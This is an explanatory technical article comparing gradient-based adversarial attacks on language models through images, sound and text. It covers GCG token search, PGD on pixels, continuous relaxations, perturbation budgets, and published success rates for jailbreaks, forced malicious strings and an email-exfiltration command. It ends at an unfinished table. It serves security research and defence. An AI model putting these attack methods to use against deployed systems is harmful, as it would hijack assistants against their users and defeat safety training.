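# Why gradient attacks are stronger on images and sound than on text

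## How language models take in text, images and sound

The first large language models handled only text. Many now also accept images and recorded speech, and each new kind of input gives attackers another way to attack the model. In an adversarial attack, someone tunes an input, usually by computer search, until the model produces the output they want. In 2023 several research groups found that an attacker who has a copy of the model can do this far more easily with an image than with text. Sound is much like images in this respect.

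In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested image and text attacks on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Each attack tried to make LLaVA answer every request with the same sentence: "Download the guide at malware.com for an interactive tour!" The image attack changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the altered picture still resembled the original. When the picture was tested on 1,000 user requests that had not been used to make it, LLaVA replied with exactly that sentence 99% of the time. The text attack used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method introduced earlier that year in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG searched for 32 tokens, the word-sized or smaller units in which a model reads text, to add to the end of each request. The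 tokens could be nonsense. The best run produced the exact sentence 13.5% of the time.

Those two numbers overstate the difference somewhat. Most of the text replies contained the sentence but added a few wrong tokens after it, and the scoring accepted only exact matches. Such pictures also had a 0% success rate when Bailey and colleagues showed them to BLIP-2, a model not used to make them. Still, the gap between 99 and 13.5 is large, and most explanations of it come back to how each kind of input enters the model.

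### Text

A language model does arithmetic on lists of numbers, so text must first be converted to numbers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) reports a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports 262,000. Each token is labeled with a whole number, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table. That row, often a couple of thousand numbers long, is the token's embedding. Training sets the rows, which don't change afterwards. Every step after the embeddings is smooth arithmetic.

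The token lookup makes text harder to attack. Tokens with consecutive numbers need not be related, so token 4,017 might be a Finnish suffix and token 4,018 a bracket. There is also nothing between them, such as a token 4,017.3. Text is therefore a discrete input, which an attacker can change only by swapping one whole token for another.

### Images

Images also reach the language model as vectors, or lists of numbers. LLaVA crops and resizes the image, cuts it into square patches and passes them through CLIP, an image encoder already trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP returns a vector for each patch. These vectors differ in length from the language model's word embeddings, so LLaVA multiplies them by a trained matrix that makes the lengths match. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, calls this matrix a projection. The language model then receives one long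 sequence, with the image's vectors followed by the text's (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 takes in an image of 896 × 896 pixels, which is about 2.4 million numbers at three colour values per pixel. The model cuts the image into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, runs them through an encoder with about 417 million parameters, averages neighbouring results until 256 vectors remain, and projects those into the language model with a single matrix. Qwen3-VL replaces the averaging and the matrix with a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of results into one vector, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In the related Qwen 2.5 VL, the vectors then go into the language model's input just as the embedding of any other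 token does, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

No step in this chain is a lookup, so the vectors it produces generally do not match any row of the token table.

In the comparison above, Bailey and colleagues allowed the text attack 32 tokens because, by their account, LLaVA turns an image into 32 tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing* reports 576 patches for LLaVA, each with its own vector. The two figures may describe different versions of LLaVA, but if the larger one is closer to correct for the model under attack, the image had up to 18 times as many positions in the model's input as the text suffix did.

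### Sound

A microphone produces samples, which are measurements of air pressure, and speech models typically use 16,000 of them per second. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical method for a small model that takes in and produces speech. Software moves a 25-millisecond window along the recording in 10-millisecond steps and measures the sound's energy in each of 128 pitch bands at each position. The result is a spectrogram, which is like a picture of the sound with time along one side and pitch along the other. An encoder shortens the spectrogram eightfold in time and processes it further. A small connecting network then converts each resulting vector to the length of a text embedding. The language model receives one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, or roughly 1,280 samples. Qwen3.8-Omni uses the same approach but produces one vector for about every 160 milliseconds.

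A designer could add a discrete step to this route by rounding each vector to the nearest entry in a fixed list. The Gemma Team state that they do not do this, and that the language model takes the audio encoder's continuous output directly. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate encoders at all. It multiplies raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels by one large matrix and treats raw 40-millisecond chunks of sound, 640 samples each, in much the same way. Some models do have a discrete step. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes tokenizers that turn images and sound into units from a fixed codebook, alongside ordinary continuous encoders.

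### Loss, gradient and white-box access

To tell whether a change to the input helped, an attacker uses the loss, a single number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The gradient gives, for every number in the input, how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Software computes all these rates together by working backwards from the loss through each operation the model performed. For the 2.4 million values of a Gemma 3 image, this takes about as much computing as a few ordinary runs of the model. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes a new gradient and repeats.

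In symbols, take an image $x$, an encoder $g$ and a projection matrix $W$, so that the embeddings are $H = W g(x)$ and the loss is some function $\mathcal{L}(H)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial x},$$

and both factors exist. For text, the embedding of token $t$ is row $E_t$ of the table. The slope of the loss with respect to $E_t$ exists as well. But $t$ is a whole number, and the rows stand in no meaningful order, so there is no slope of $E_t$ with respect to $t$. A text attacker therefore does have a gradient, and it points from the current embedding towards a better one. The trouble is that the table almost never has a row at the spot it points to. Zou and colleagues use this gradient as a hint about which swaps are worth trying, and then run the model on the candidates to see which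 of them really lower the loss.

An image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so pixels are not perfectly continuous either. Bailey and colleagues let the values vary freely during the search and rounded them at the end. The rounding did little harm because the steps between values are so small.

All of this requires the model's weights. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, include even the training data in that knowledge. Bailey and colleagues assume only that the attacker can compute gradients of the output with respect to the image. Anyone can do so for a model with public weights, such as LLaVA or Gemma 4, though it may take some engineering. Carlini, Nasr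 and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, built their own version of each model that was differentiable all the way from the pixels to the scores used to pick the next token. Outsiders can't compute these gradients for a model with private weights, so they must hope that an attack built on another model also works on it.

### The target string

What does the attacker put in the loss? Usually a target string, the exact text that the model should produce or begin with. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Zou and colleagues write the input as $x_{1:n}$ and the target as $H$ further tokens (here $H$ is a length, not the embeddings above). The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it, and the loss is the negative logarithm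 of that product, which turns it into a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\right).$$

Suppose a target has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The product is 0.045 and the loss is 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 3.10. About three quarters of the loss comes from the middle token, so the gradient will push hardest there. The sum also takes little compute. The attacker adds the target after the input and gets every probability from a single run, each calculated as if the model had already got the earlier tokens right. If the model wrote freely and the attacker then judged the result, the attacker would have to work backwards through one run per token.

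To make one picture work for any user, Bailey and colleagues added up this loss over a training set of 52,000 different requests.

For harmful requests, the target is usually only an opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Both Carlini and colleagues and Zou and colleagues found that a model which starts this way tends to go on to answer. Zou and colleagues included the request in the target because a suffix optimized only for the word "Sure" could succeed by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. But a search can still find an input that produces the opening and no answer. When Bailey and colleagues removed all limits on how far the picture could change, the share of harmful requests that LLaVA answered fell to 64%, from about 90% under tighter limits. They guessed that the model had learned to reproduce the opening line and then did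 not answer.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the model's loss on the correct answer and does not care what the model produces instead. This is easier than making the model produce a specific output, so success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks aren't directly comparable.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its safety training tells it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act for the third party instead. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people keep confusing the two terms. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction between a malicious user and a malicious third party, and add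 that the third party may have to work under stricter constraints, while a jailbreaker does not need to be stealthy. Usage varies somewhat. Vassilev and colleagues call the third-party case "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" for users who try to override an application designer's instructions.

Most experiments on gradient attacks measure jailbreaks or forced strings. Forcing a string is fairly close to an injection, because an AI assistant acts by writing text that other software reads as commands, so an attacker who controls the text controls the action. Bailey and colleagues tested a version of this by trying to make LLaVA write a correctly formed command that would email the user's request to the attacker. Images altered within a limit on pixel changes succeeded up to 96% of the time, while the text suffix never did. But these attacks targeted a model on its own, and the attackers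 had its weights. An assistant in use also has instructions from its designer, other material in its context and perhaps a check before it sends anything, and the attacker may know none of this.

Jailbreak results are weaker evidence about injection because refusing a harmful request and ignoring a stranger's instruction are different abilities, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. The gap between images and text also depends on the goal chosen for the attack. In jailbreaks of the same LLaVA model, the text suffix reached 82% success and the best images 92%. The gap is probably smaller for jailbreaks because many replies count as a success, while only one reply matches the exact sentence about malware.com.

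### Three explanations

Carlini and colleagues think text looks safer than it is because the programs that search for text attacks are weak. They conjectured in 2023 that better programs might do to text-only models what adversarial images had already done to models that accept images. Fort (2023) argues in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* that an attacker who sets continuous vectors controls far more of the input than one who picks tokens, and that control over the output grows in proportion. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trace the weakness to image attacks mainly to the image encoder, which in most models has not been trained to resist attacks. They report that using encoders with such training reduces the weakness.

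These explanations can all be partly right, but they lead to different forecasts. If text attacks are weaker because the search methods are poor, better search would close the gap by making text as easy to attack as images. If the encoders are the weak point, sturdier ones would close it by making images and sound harder to attack, although it is harder to see how that would work for a model like the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has no separate encoder. If the gap comes from how much control the attacker has over the input, it should last as long as models take in pixels and audio samples as continuous numbers. The answer matters most for AI agents that work from screenshots or take spoken orders, since a stranger can often get a picture onto the screen or a sound into the room.

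## Gradient descent on pixels and greedy search over tokens, step by step

Comparing gradient descent on pixels with greedy search over tokens, one step at a time, helps us judge whether text attacks fail only because the search is poor. Both methods start from the gradient of the loss on a target string, but they differ in what the attacker can do with it.

### Many small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known account of why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. They start with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the input $x$, the output becomes

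$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The best attack moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ input values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output changes by $\varepsilon m n$. A larger image has a larger $n$, so the same $\varepsilon$ changes the output more.

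Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, which has 150,528 values. Put the values on a scale from 0 to 1 and let each change by 8/255. Suppose the loss is linear in the pixels, with an average slope of 0.001. Moving one value by its whole allowance then changes the loss by about 0.00003, and nobody looking at the picture would notice. Moving all of them in the right direction changes it by

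$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7 .$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the target string's probability, so a drop of 4.7 makes the string about 110 times as likely. A probability of 0.5% would rise to about 55%.

The gain comes from changing every pixel in the right direction. With random noise of the same size, about half the changes would help the attacker and half would hurt, so the loss would typically move by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.012. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same difference in training. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training on digits with random noise left that error rate at 86% to 90%, while training on adversarial digits cut it to 17.9%.

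Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. To test this, they computed the gradient once and took a single full-sized step along its sign, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the loss. For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, this is the most damaging step of its size, and it raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. The step also worked on deep networks. It changed the label that GoogLeNet, a photo classifier, gave to a picture, although no pixel value moved by more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

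The linear explanation is disputed. Networks made of piecewise-linear units divide the input space into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than lines in random directions do, and concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. This is evidence against a single constant slope across the whole budget. But the arithmetic above requires only that most of the small effects add up, and an attacker can measure the slope again along the way.

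### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the method that keeps measuring. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, usually well below $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ projects the image back to the nearest allowed one. The sign is plus because Mądry and colleagues wanted to raise a classifier's loss on the correct answer. An attacker with a target string uses a minus sign to lower the loss on that string.

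With a limit on each pixel, the projection is clipping. A value that starts at 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8, may range from 112 to 128. Four upward steps of 2 take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the attacker sets it back to 128. If the slope for that pixel later changes sign, the value moves down again. Every step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has.

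Repeating the gradient step makes the attack much stronger. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) compared one step with ten on language models, changing the embeddings of harmful prompts directly so that the input was continuous. Qwen2.5-3B complied 24.5% of the time after one step and 72.1% after ten, while Llama-2-7B complied 18.6% and 49.3% of the time. If the loss were linear over the budget, the first step would already be the best one, so the other nine would add nothing.

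The starting point hardly affects how well PGD does, at least on the small classifiers of digits and photos that Mądry and colleagues tested. This matters because the loss of a deep network has a great many local optima, and PGD only moves towards a nearby one. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points would be, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they allow that isolated better points might exist. Because the classifiers were small, the result is only indirect evidence about a model like LLaVA.

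### Greedy coordinate gradient

An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they can change a pixel by 2 on a scale of 255. To use the gradient, the attacker first writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the token's row. The multiplication also works with other numbers in the list, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry, even though only one-hot lists correspond to real text.

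*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used these slopes to attack a classifier that sorts news stories by reading them character by character. To estimate the effect of changing character *a* to character *b*, it subtracts the slope for *a* from the slope for *b*. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible flip in the story. Testing the flips directly would take a separate run for each. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

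Zou and colleagues built GCG on the same estimate. With a suffix of 20 tokens and the settings from their experiments, one step goes like this:

1. The attacker runs the model forward and backward once, which gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position the attacker shortlists the 256 tokens whose slopes promise the largest fall in the loss. That makes 5,120 possible swaps.
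3. The attacker draws 512 of these swaps at random, makes each one in its own copy of the text, and runs the model on all 512 copies to get their true losses.
4. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new text.

Zou and colleagues repeat this 500 times, so the attacker runs the model on about 256,000 candidate texts and makes at most 500 single-token changes. As written, their algorithm accepts the best of the 512 copies even when that copy is worse than the text it replaces. A PGD step on the image above adjusts 150,528 numbers with one forward and one backward pass.

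A small difference in the search can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position first and tests token replacements only there, whereas GCG tests them across the whole suffix. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt made the chat model Vicuna produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases and GCG in 88%.

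Testing takes most of the time. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnGCG* that 500 steps take about 75 minutes, and they cut this fivefold by reusing the computation for the part of the prompt that all the candidates share. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* describes using a smaller model to discard poor candidates before the large model tests them, which made the attack on Llama-2 up to 5.6 times as fast. Both methods speed up testing but don't improve the gradient's predictions of which swaps to test.

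### Why a token swap is a long jump

The guess is a straight-line extrapolation. Let $e_i$ be the embedding now at position $i$ and $E_v$ the embedding of a candidate token $v$. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write out the first-order estimate of the loss after the swap:

$$\mathcal{L}(E_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^\top (E_v - e_i).$$

The terms that contain only $e_i$ are the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates by $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^\top E_v$ gives the same order. This product is the slope for token $v$ in the one-hot list.

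PGD relies on the same kind of estimate, but the attacks differ in how far they extrapolate from it. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) points out that changes to an image stay within a small range, where a straight line fits the loss well, while the distance between two tokens' embeddings can be large.

A toy example shows how badly a linear estimate of the loss can fail for a token swap. Suppose that along one line through embedding space the loss is $(z-1)^2$, and that the present token sits at $z=0$, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a pixel-sized step to $z=0.03$, the estimate is 0.94, very close to the true loss of 0.9409. Now suppose the next token on the line sits at $z=3$. The estimate there is −5, which is impossible because this loss can't fall below zero, and the true loss is 4. Judged by the gradient, the swap looks very good, but it makes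 the loss four times as large. The loss is lowest at $z=1$, but there is no token there, so an attacker can't correct the overshoot by taking a smaller step, as they could with a pixel.

Distance also distorts the ranking. The estimated gain is the length of the jump times the cosine of its angle from the downhill direction. A token 10 units away at 60° from downhill scores 5, while a token 4 units away at 20° scores about 3.8, so GCG ranks the first one higher even though it moves mostly sideways. Xu and colleagues argue that this leads to large, misdirected updates, and their method compares directions before it considers distance. How much the slopes help GCG is disputed, since Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues found that ranking swaps by slope is only slightly better than chance.

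In the linear approximation, the effects of a hundred thousand pixel changes add up, so the attacker can make them all at once. But two token swaps that each lower the loss may raise it together, because each changes the context in which the model reads the other. GCG avoids this problem by making one swap per step and then recomputing the gradient, which makes it slow.

### Counting the possible suffixes

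If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix can take $50{,}000^{20}$ forms, or about $10^{94}$. An attacker can try only a tiny fraction of these. Even at a single step, GCG tests only 512 of a million possible swaps.

Text is hard to attack because the attacker gets so little guidance through the $10^{94}$ options. The number of options doesn't explain the difficulty, since the image in the worked example has far more. With a budget of 8 levels up or down, each of its 150,528 values can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly $10^{185{,}000}$ possible pictures. The attacker never needs to look through them, because the gradient gives a reliable direction for every pixel at once and neighbouring pictures have nearly the same loss. In text, changing a single token can change the loss a lot.

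Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues also prove that finding the best text input is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a method that solved every case efficiently would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems. They show that a small two-layer network can be built to check a logic formula, so that finding the input with the lowest output amounts to solving the formula. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, which limits how much we can conclude from it about any particular one. Chatbots aren't trained to encode logic formulas, and GCG often succeeds against them.

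### Mixing tokens and rounding back

An attacker can try making text continuous during the search and turning it back into tokens at the end, an approach called continuous relaxation. At each position, the attacker replaces the single token with a set of nonnegative weights over the whole vocabulary that add up to 1. The embedding becomes the weighted average of the token embeddings. Because the weights can change smoothly, ordinary gradient descent works on them.

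Gradient attacks on language models are strong when they can optimise continuous embeddings instead of discrete tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a harmless version, in which the researchers optimised 20 embeddings, not restricted to mixtures of tokens, to push a model's internal state towards answering in German. After 150 steps, Gemma-2-2B answered in German on 97% of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 93%. The researchers take this as a sign that the search over discrete tokens had limited their earlier attempts with real text. When they doubled the strength of the push, the Qwen model's rate fell to 70%, because it often produced no output.

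But an attacker who reaches the model through a text box, a web page or an email can send only tokens. At the end of the search, the attacker has to replace each mixture with a single token, usually the one with the largest weight. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) defines the resulting drop in the attack's performance as the projection gap.

The toy example shows where the gap comes from. A mixture of two thirds of the token at $z=0$ and one third of the token at $z=3$ sits at $z=1$, where the loss is zero. Rounding picks the heavier token, which returns the attacker to $z=0$ and a loss of 1. Rounding does more damage in a real suffix, because the attacker rounds 20 positions and the optimiser had tuned the weights at each one to fit the mixtures at the other 19, which rounding has replaced with single tokens.

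Rounding an image undoes far less of the attack's progress, since it moves each pixel value by at most half a level. In the worked example, if all 150,528 rounding errors pointed the wrong way, rounding would raise the loss by 0.3, after the attack had lowered it by 4.7. If the errors pointed in random directions, the effect would be too small to notice.

*GhostPrompt* (2026) alters an image and a text suffix in turn to get the same response from a model that accepts both. Only the suffix needs a relaxation and a final step in which the attacker takes the most probable token at each position.

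Zou and colleagues tested two early relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, on producing exact harmful strings. GBDA draws random mixtures of tokens and gradually makes them sharper. PEZ rounds to real tokens at every step and applies the resulting gradient to the continuous version underneath. Both methods scored 0% on Vicuna and on Llama-2, while GCG scored 88% and 57%.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, got much better results by adapting the image method almost unchanged. They take a gradient step on the mixture weights and then project back to the allowed set. If the weights of three tokens after a step are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, the projection subtracts 0.15 from each and sets anything negative to zero, which leaves 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This plays the same role as clipping a pixel, and it also removes most tokens from the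 mixture. A second projection pushes the remaining weight towards fewer tokens. For one prompt on the model Falcon, the two projections together reduced the number of candidate tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. After every step, the method also rounds the whole suffix, measures the true loss of the rounded text, and keeps the best one so far.

On Vicuna this reached 87% success with 60 seconds of computing per prompt, against 83% for GCG, and Geisler and colleagues report that it needs up to ten times less time for the same result. GBDA reached 40% in the same test, compared with 4% in Zou and colleagues' experiments on a similar jailbreak task with a Vicuna model. The difference could come from tuning, since Geisler and colleagues tried 128 settings for GBDA, or from scoring, since they judged replies by looking for refusal phrases. Most of the gain over GBDA seems to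 come from optimising the weights directly instead of through random draws. The second projection and a flexible suffix length lowered the average loss from 0.092 to 0.078, a difference about the size of the uncertainty. Rounding also remained a problem, because the search can run for many steps without finding a better rounded text. Geisler and colleagues say that effective real prompts seem much harder to find than relaxed ones.

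Soft-GCG, the method of Cakar and colleagues, goes back to random draws. At each position it keeps a score for every token, adds random noise, and turns the scores into a mixture of tokens. A temperature setting controls how evenly the mixture spreads. It starts high and falls until almost all the weight at each position is on one token, so the final rounding loses little. A run against Llama-2-7B took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware. Cakar and colleagues report this as a 33-fold speed-up. Soft-GCG is faster because it doesn't have to test 512 candidates at each step.

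They also report a higher success rate than GCG's, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. In another experiment in the same paper, this rule gave Llama-2 a success rate of 39% on harmful requests with no attack at all, and 76% with a short GCG run. Both rates were 0% when measured with two classifiers trained to recognise harmful replies. The speed-up looks well supported, but it is hard to say how many of the fast attacks got a harmful answer. Success also fell as the target model grew, from 58% on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 34% on the 4-billion version and none on the 12-billion version. Cakar and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from better safety training and how much from Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which gives the method more weights to optimise. The conference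 abstract of this work, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, gives the same speed-up but reverses the finding on whether it works better to suppress refusal at one place in the network or everywhere.

Functional homotopy, the method of Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, avoids rounding by applying gradient descent to the model's weights, which are continuous, instead of to the tokens. The attacker first trains the model to stop refusing, saving copies that become easier to attack as training proceeds. The attacker then finds a suffix for the easiest copy, uses it as the starting point for a slightly stronger one, and continues until reaching the original model. The suffix consists of real tokens throughout.

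The search within each stage swaps tokens at random and keeps the swaps that help, without using gradients. After 1,000 steps, the attack got harmful answers from Llama-2 on 99.5% of 200 requests and from Llama-3 on 76.5%, as judged by a separate model. GCG reached 63.5% and 59%. The same random search without the chain of weakened models reached 37.5% and 47%, so most of the improvement came from starting each search close to a solution. The attacker needs to be able to retrain the model as well as read its weights, which anyone with enough computing power can do with an open model.

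## Perturbation budgets and the success rates of white-box image attacks

An attack's success rate depends on how far the attacker may change the input and on which replies count as successes. Researchers limit the change with a perturbation budget, which they measure differently for images, sound and text.

### What the budgets measure

The most common budget for images is an $L_\infty$ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value at ε. An $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 12, roughly the same as turning 50 black pixels white.

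For sound, the budget usually limits the peak of the added noise relative to the peak of the recording, measured in decibels. At −30 decibels, the noise's peak amplitude is about 3% of the recording's.

Text attacks have two budgets. One limits the number of tokens the attacker may add or change, and the other limits perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the model predicted each token about as well as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely options. Ordinary prose scores low, and the nonsense suffixes that GCG tends to find score very high.

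Pixel and loudness limits serve as proxies for human perception, because people are less likely to notice a smaller change. A perplexity limit has a similar purpose, since text that a language model finds predictable tends to look like something a person wrote. Researchers set a token limit to keep the search manageable or, as Bailey and colleagues did, to match the number of positions an image takes up. This limit doesn't keep the change from being noticed, since anyone who reads a prompt with 20 nonsense tokens at the end will see them. An ε of 8/255 and a 20-token suffix therefore measure different things, and it makes no sense to call either one the smaller budget.

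### Counting the choices

One way to put both on a common scale is to count the different inputs each budget allows, in bits. Every extra bit doubles the number of options. For the 224 × 224 image, with 17 possible settings per value at ε = 8/255, and for 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the counts are

$$150{,}528 \times \log_2 17 \approx 615{,}000 \text{ bits}, \qquad 20 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 312 \text{ bits}.$$

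A suffix would need about 39,000 tokens to match the image. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did a similar calculation in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* for an image with no limit on the changes. They counted about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible images (1.2 million bits), compared with $10^{128}$ possible texts of 32 words (425 bits).

A perplexity limit further reduces the number of texts an attacker can choose from. If a text of $n$ tokens has a perplexity of at most $P$, the language model gives it a probability of at least $P^{-n}$. The probabilities of all texts of that length add up to 1, so at most $P^n$ texts can meet the limit. With 20 tokens and a perplexity limit of 50, the attacker can choose from at most $50^{20}$ texts, which is at most 113 bits of choice.

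These are all upper bounds, and the one for images is very loose. This is partly because pixels near black or white have fewer than 17 settings, but mostly because the encoder discards information. MiniGPT-4, an open model that Qi and colleagues attacked, turns the whole picture into 32 vectors. Developers train encoders to capture what a picture shows, so a huge number of slightly different pixel patterns produce nearly the same vectors.

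Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, asked DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to read text from images, to transcribe images of shuffled book passages. The transcriptions were nearly perfect below 5,000 characters and collapsed above 15,000. This happened even when the letters in the short and long texts were the same size, so small print wasn't the cause. An uncompressed image of 1024 × 1024 pixels takes about 25 million bits, while 15,000 characters at 8 bits each take 120,000, so the model could not recover an amount of text equal to half a percent of the raw data. This is a test of reading, and an attacker might steer the vectors in ways unrelated to readable text, but it suggests that the 615,000 bits greatly overstate what reaches the language model.

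The bit count is also a poor guide to success. When Bailey and colleagues tried to make the model output their sentence about malware.com, images with ε = 2/255 never worked and images with ε = 4/255 worked 94% of the time, though the count rose only from about 350,000 bits to 477,000. In jailbreaks, images at 2/255 succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 4% for an unaltered picture, while the 32-token GCG suffix, which has about 500 bits, succeeded 82% of the time. If the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, doubling ε doubles how far the attacker can lower it, but going from 2/255 to 4/255 adds less than one bit per pixel value.

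### The 100% result

Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter, and two versions of MiniGPT-4, one of them trained further on human ratings of its replies. Each attack started from an image of random noise and ran PGD for at most 500 steps to make the model answer an ordinary message with a short toxic phrase. They set ε so high that it imposed no real limit. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on all four models, whereas the text attacks then available mostly failed at similar tasks.

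The attacks also needed little change to the starting image. The average $L_2$ distance was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. If the images were 224 × 224 with pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.86 would typically change each value by about 0.6 levels out of 255, and a distance of 3.91 by about 2.6 levels. The other models' distances were only 3 to 4.5 times LLaVA's, although Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable.

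The test's design made success easier. Each attack used its own image, which had to work in only one conversation. Carlini and colleagues also counted a reply as toxic if the chosen word appeared anywhere in it. In their text experiments, they therefore counted a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was kidding.

They also set the temperature to 0, which switches sampling off, so the model always writes the most likely token. Suppose an attack gives each token of a three-token target phrase a probability of 0.4, and every alternative is less likely. With sampling off, the model writes the phrase every time. With ordinary sampling, it writes the phrase 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. An attacker who knows the model will sample can keep optimising until the probabilities are close to 1, but a test at temperature 0 doesn't show how often this works.

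The high success rates do extend beyond this easy setting, since Bailey and colleagues reached 99% on new requests while counting only exact matches.

### How success changes with the budget

Qi and colleagues tested a looser goal with sampling switched on. They started from a photo of a panda and ran 5,000 steps of PGD to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to write any of 66 hateful sentences. They then showed the model the picture with each of 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each, and read them to see whether the model had complied. The unlimited attack started from random noise instead of the panda. For comparison, they searched for 32 text tokens using the same loss. The table gives the percentage of replies that carried out the instruction.

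| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
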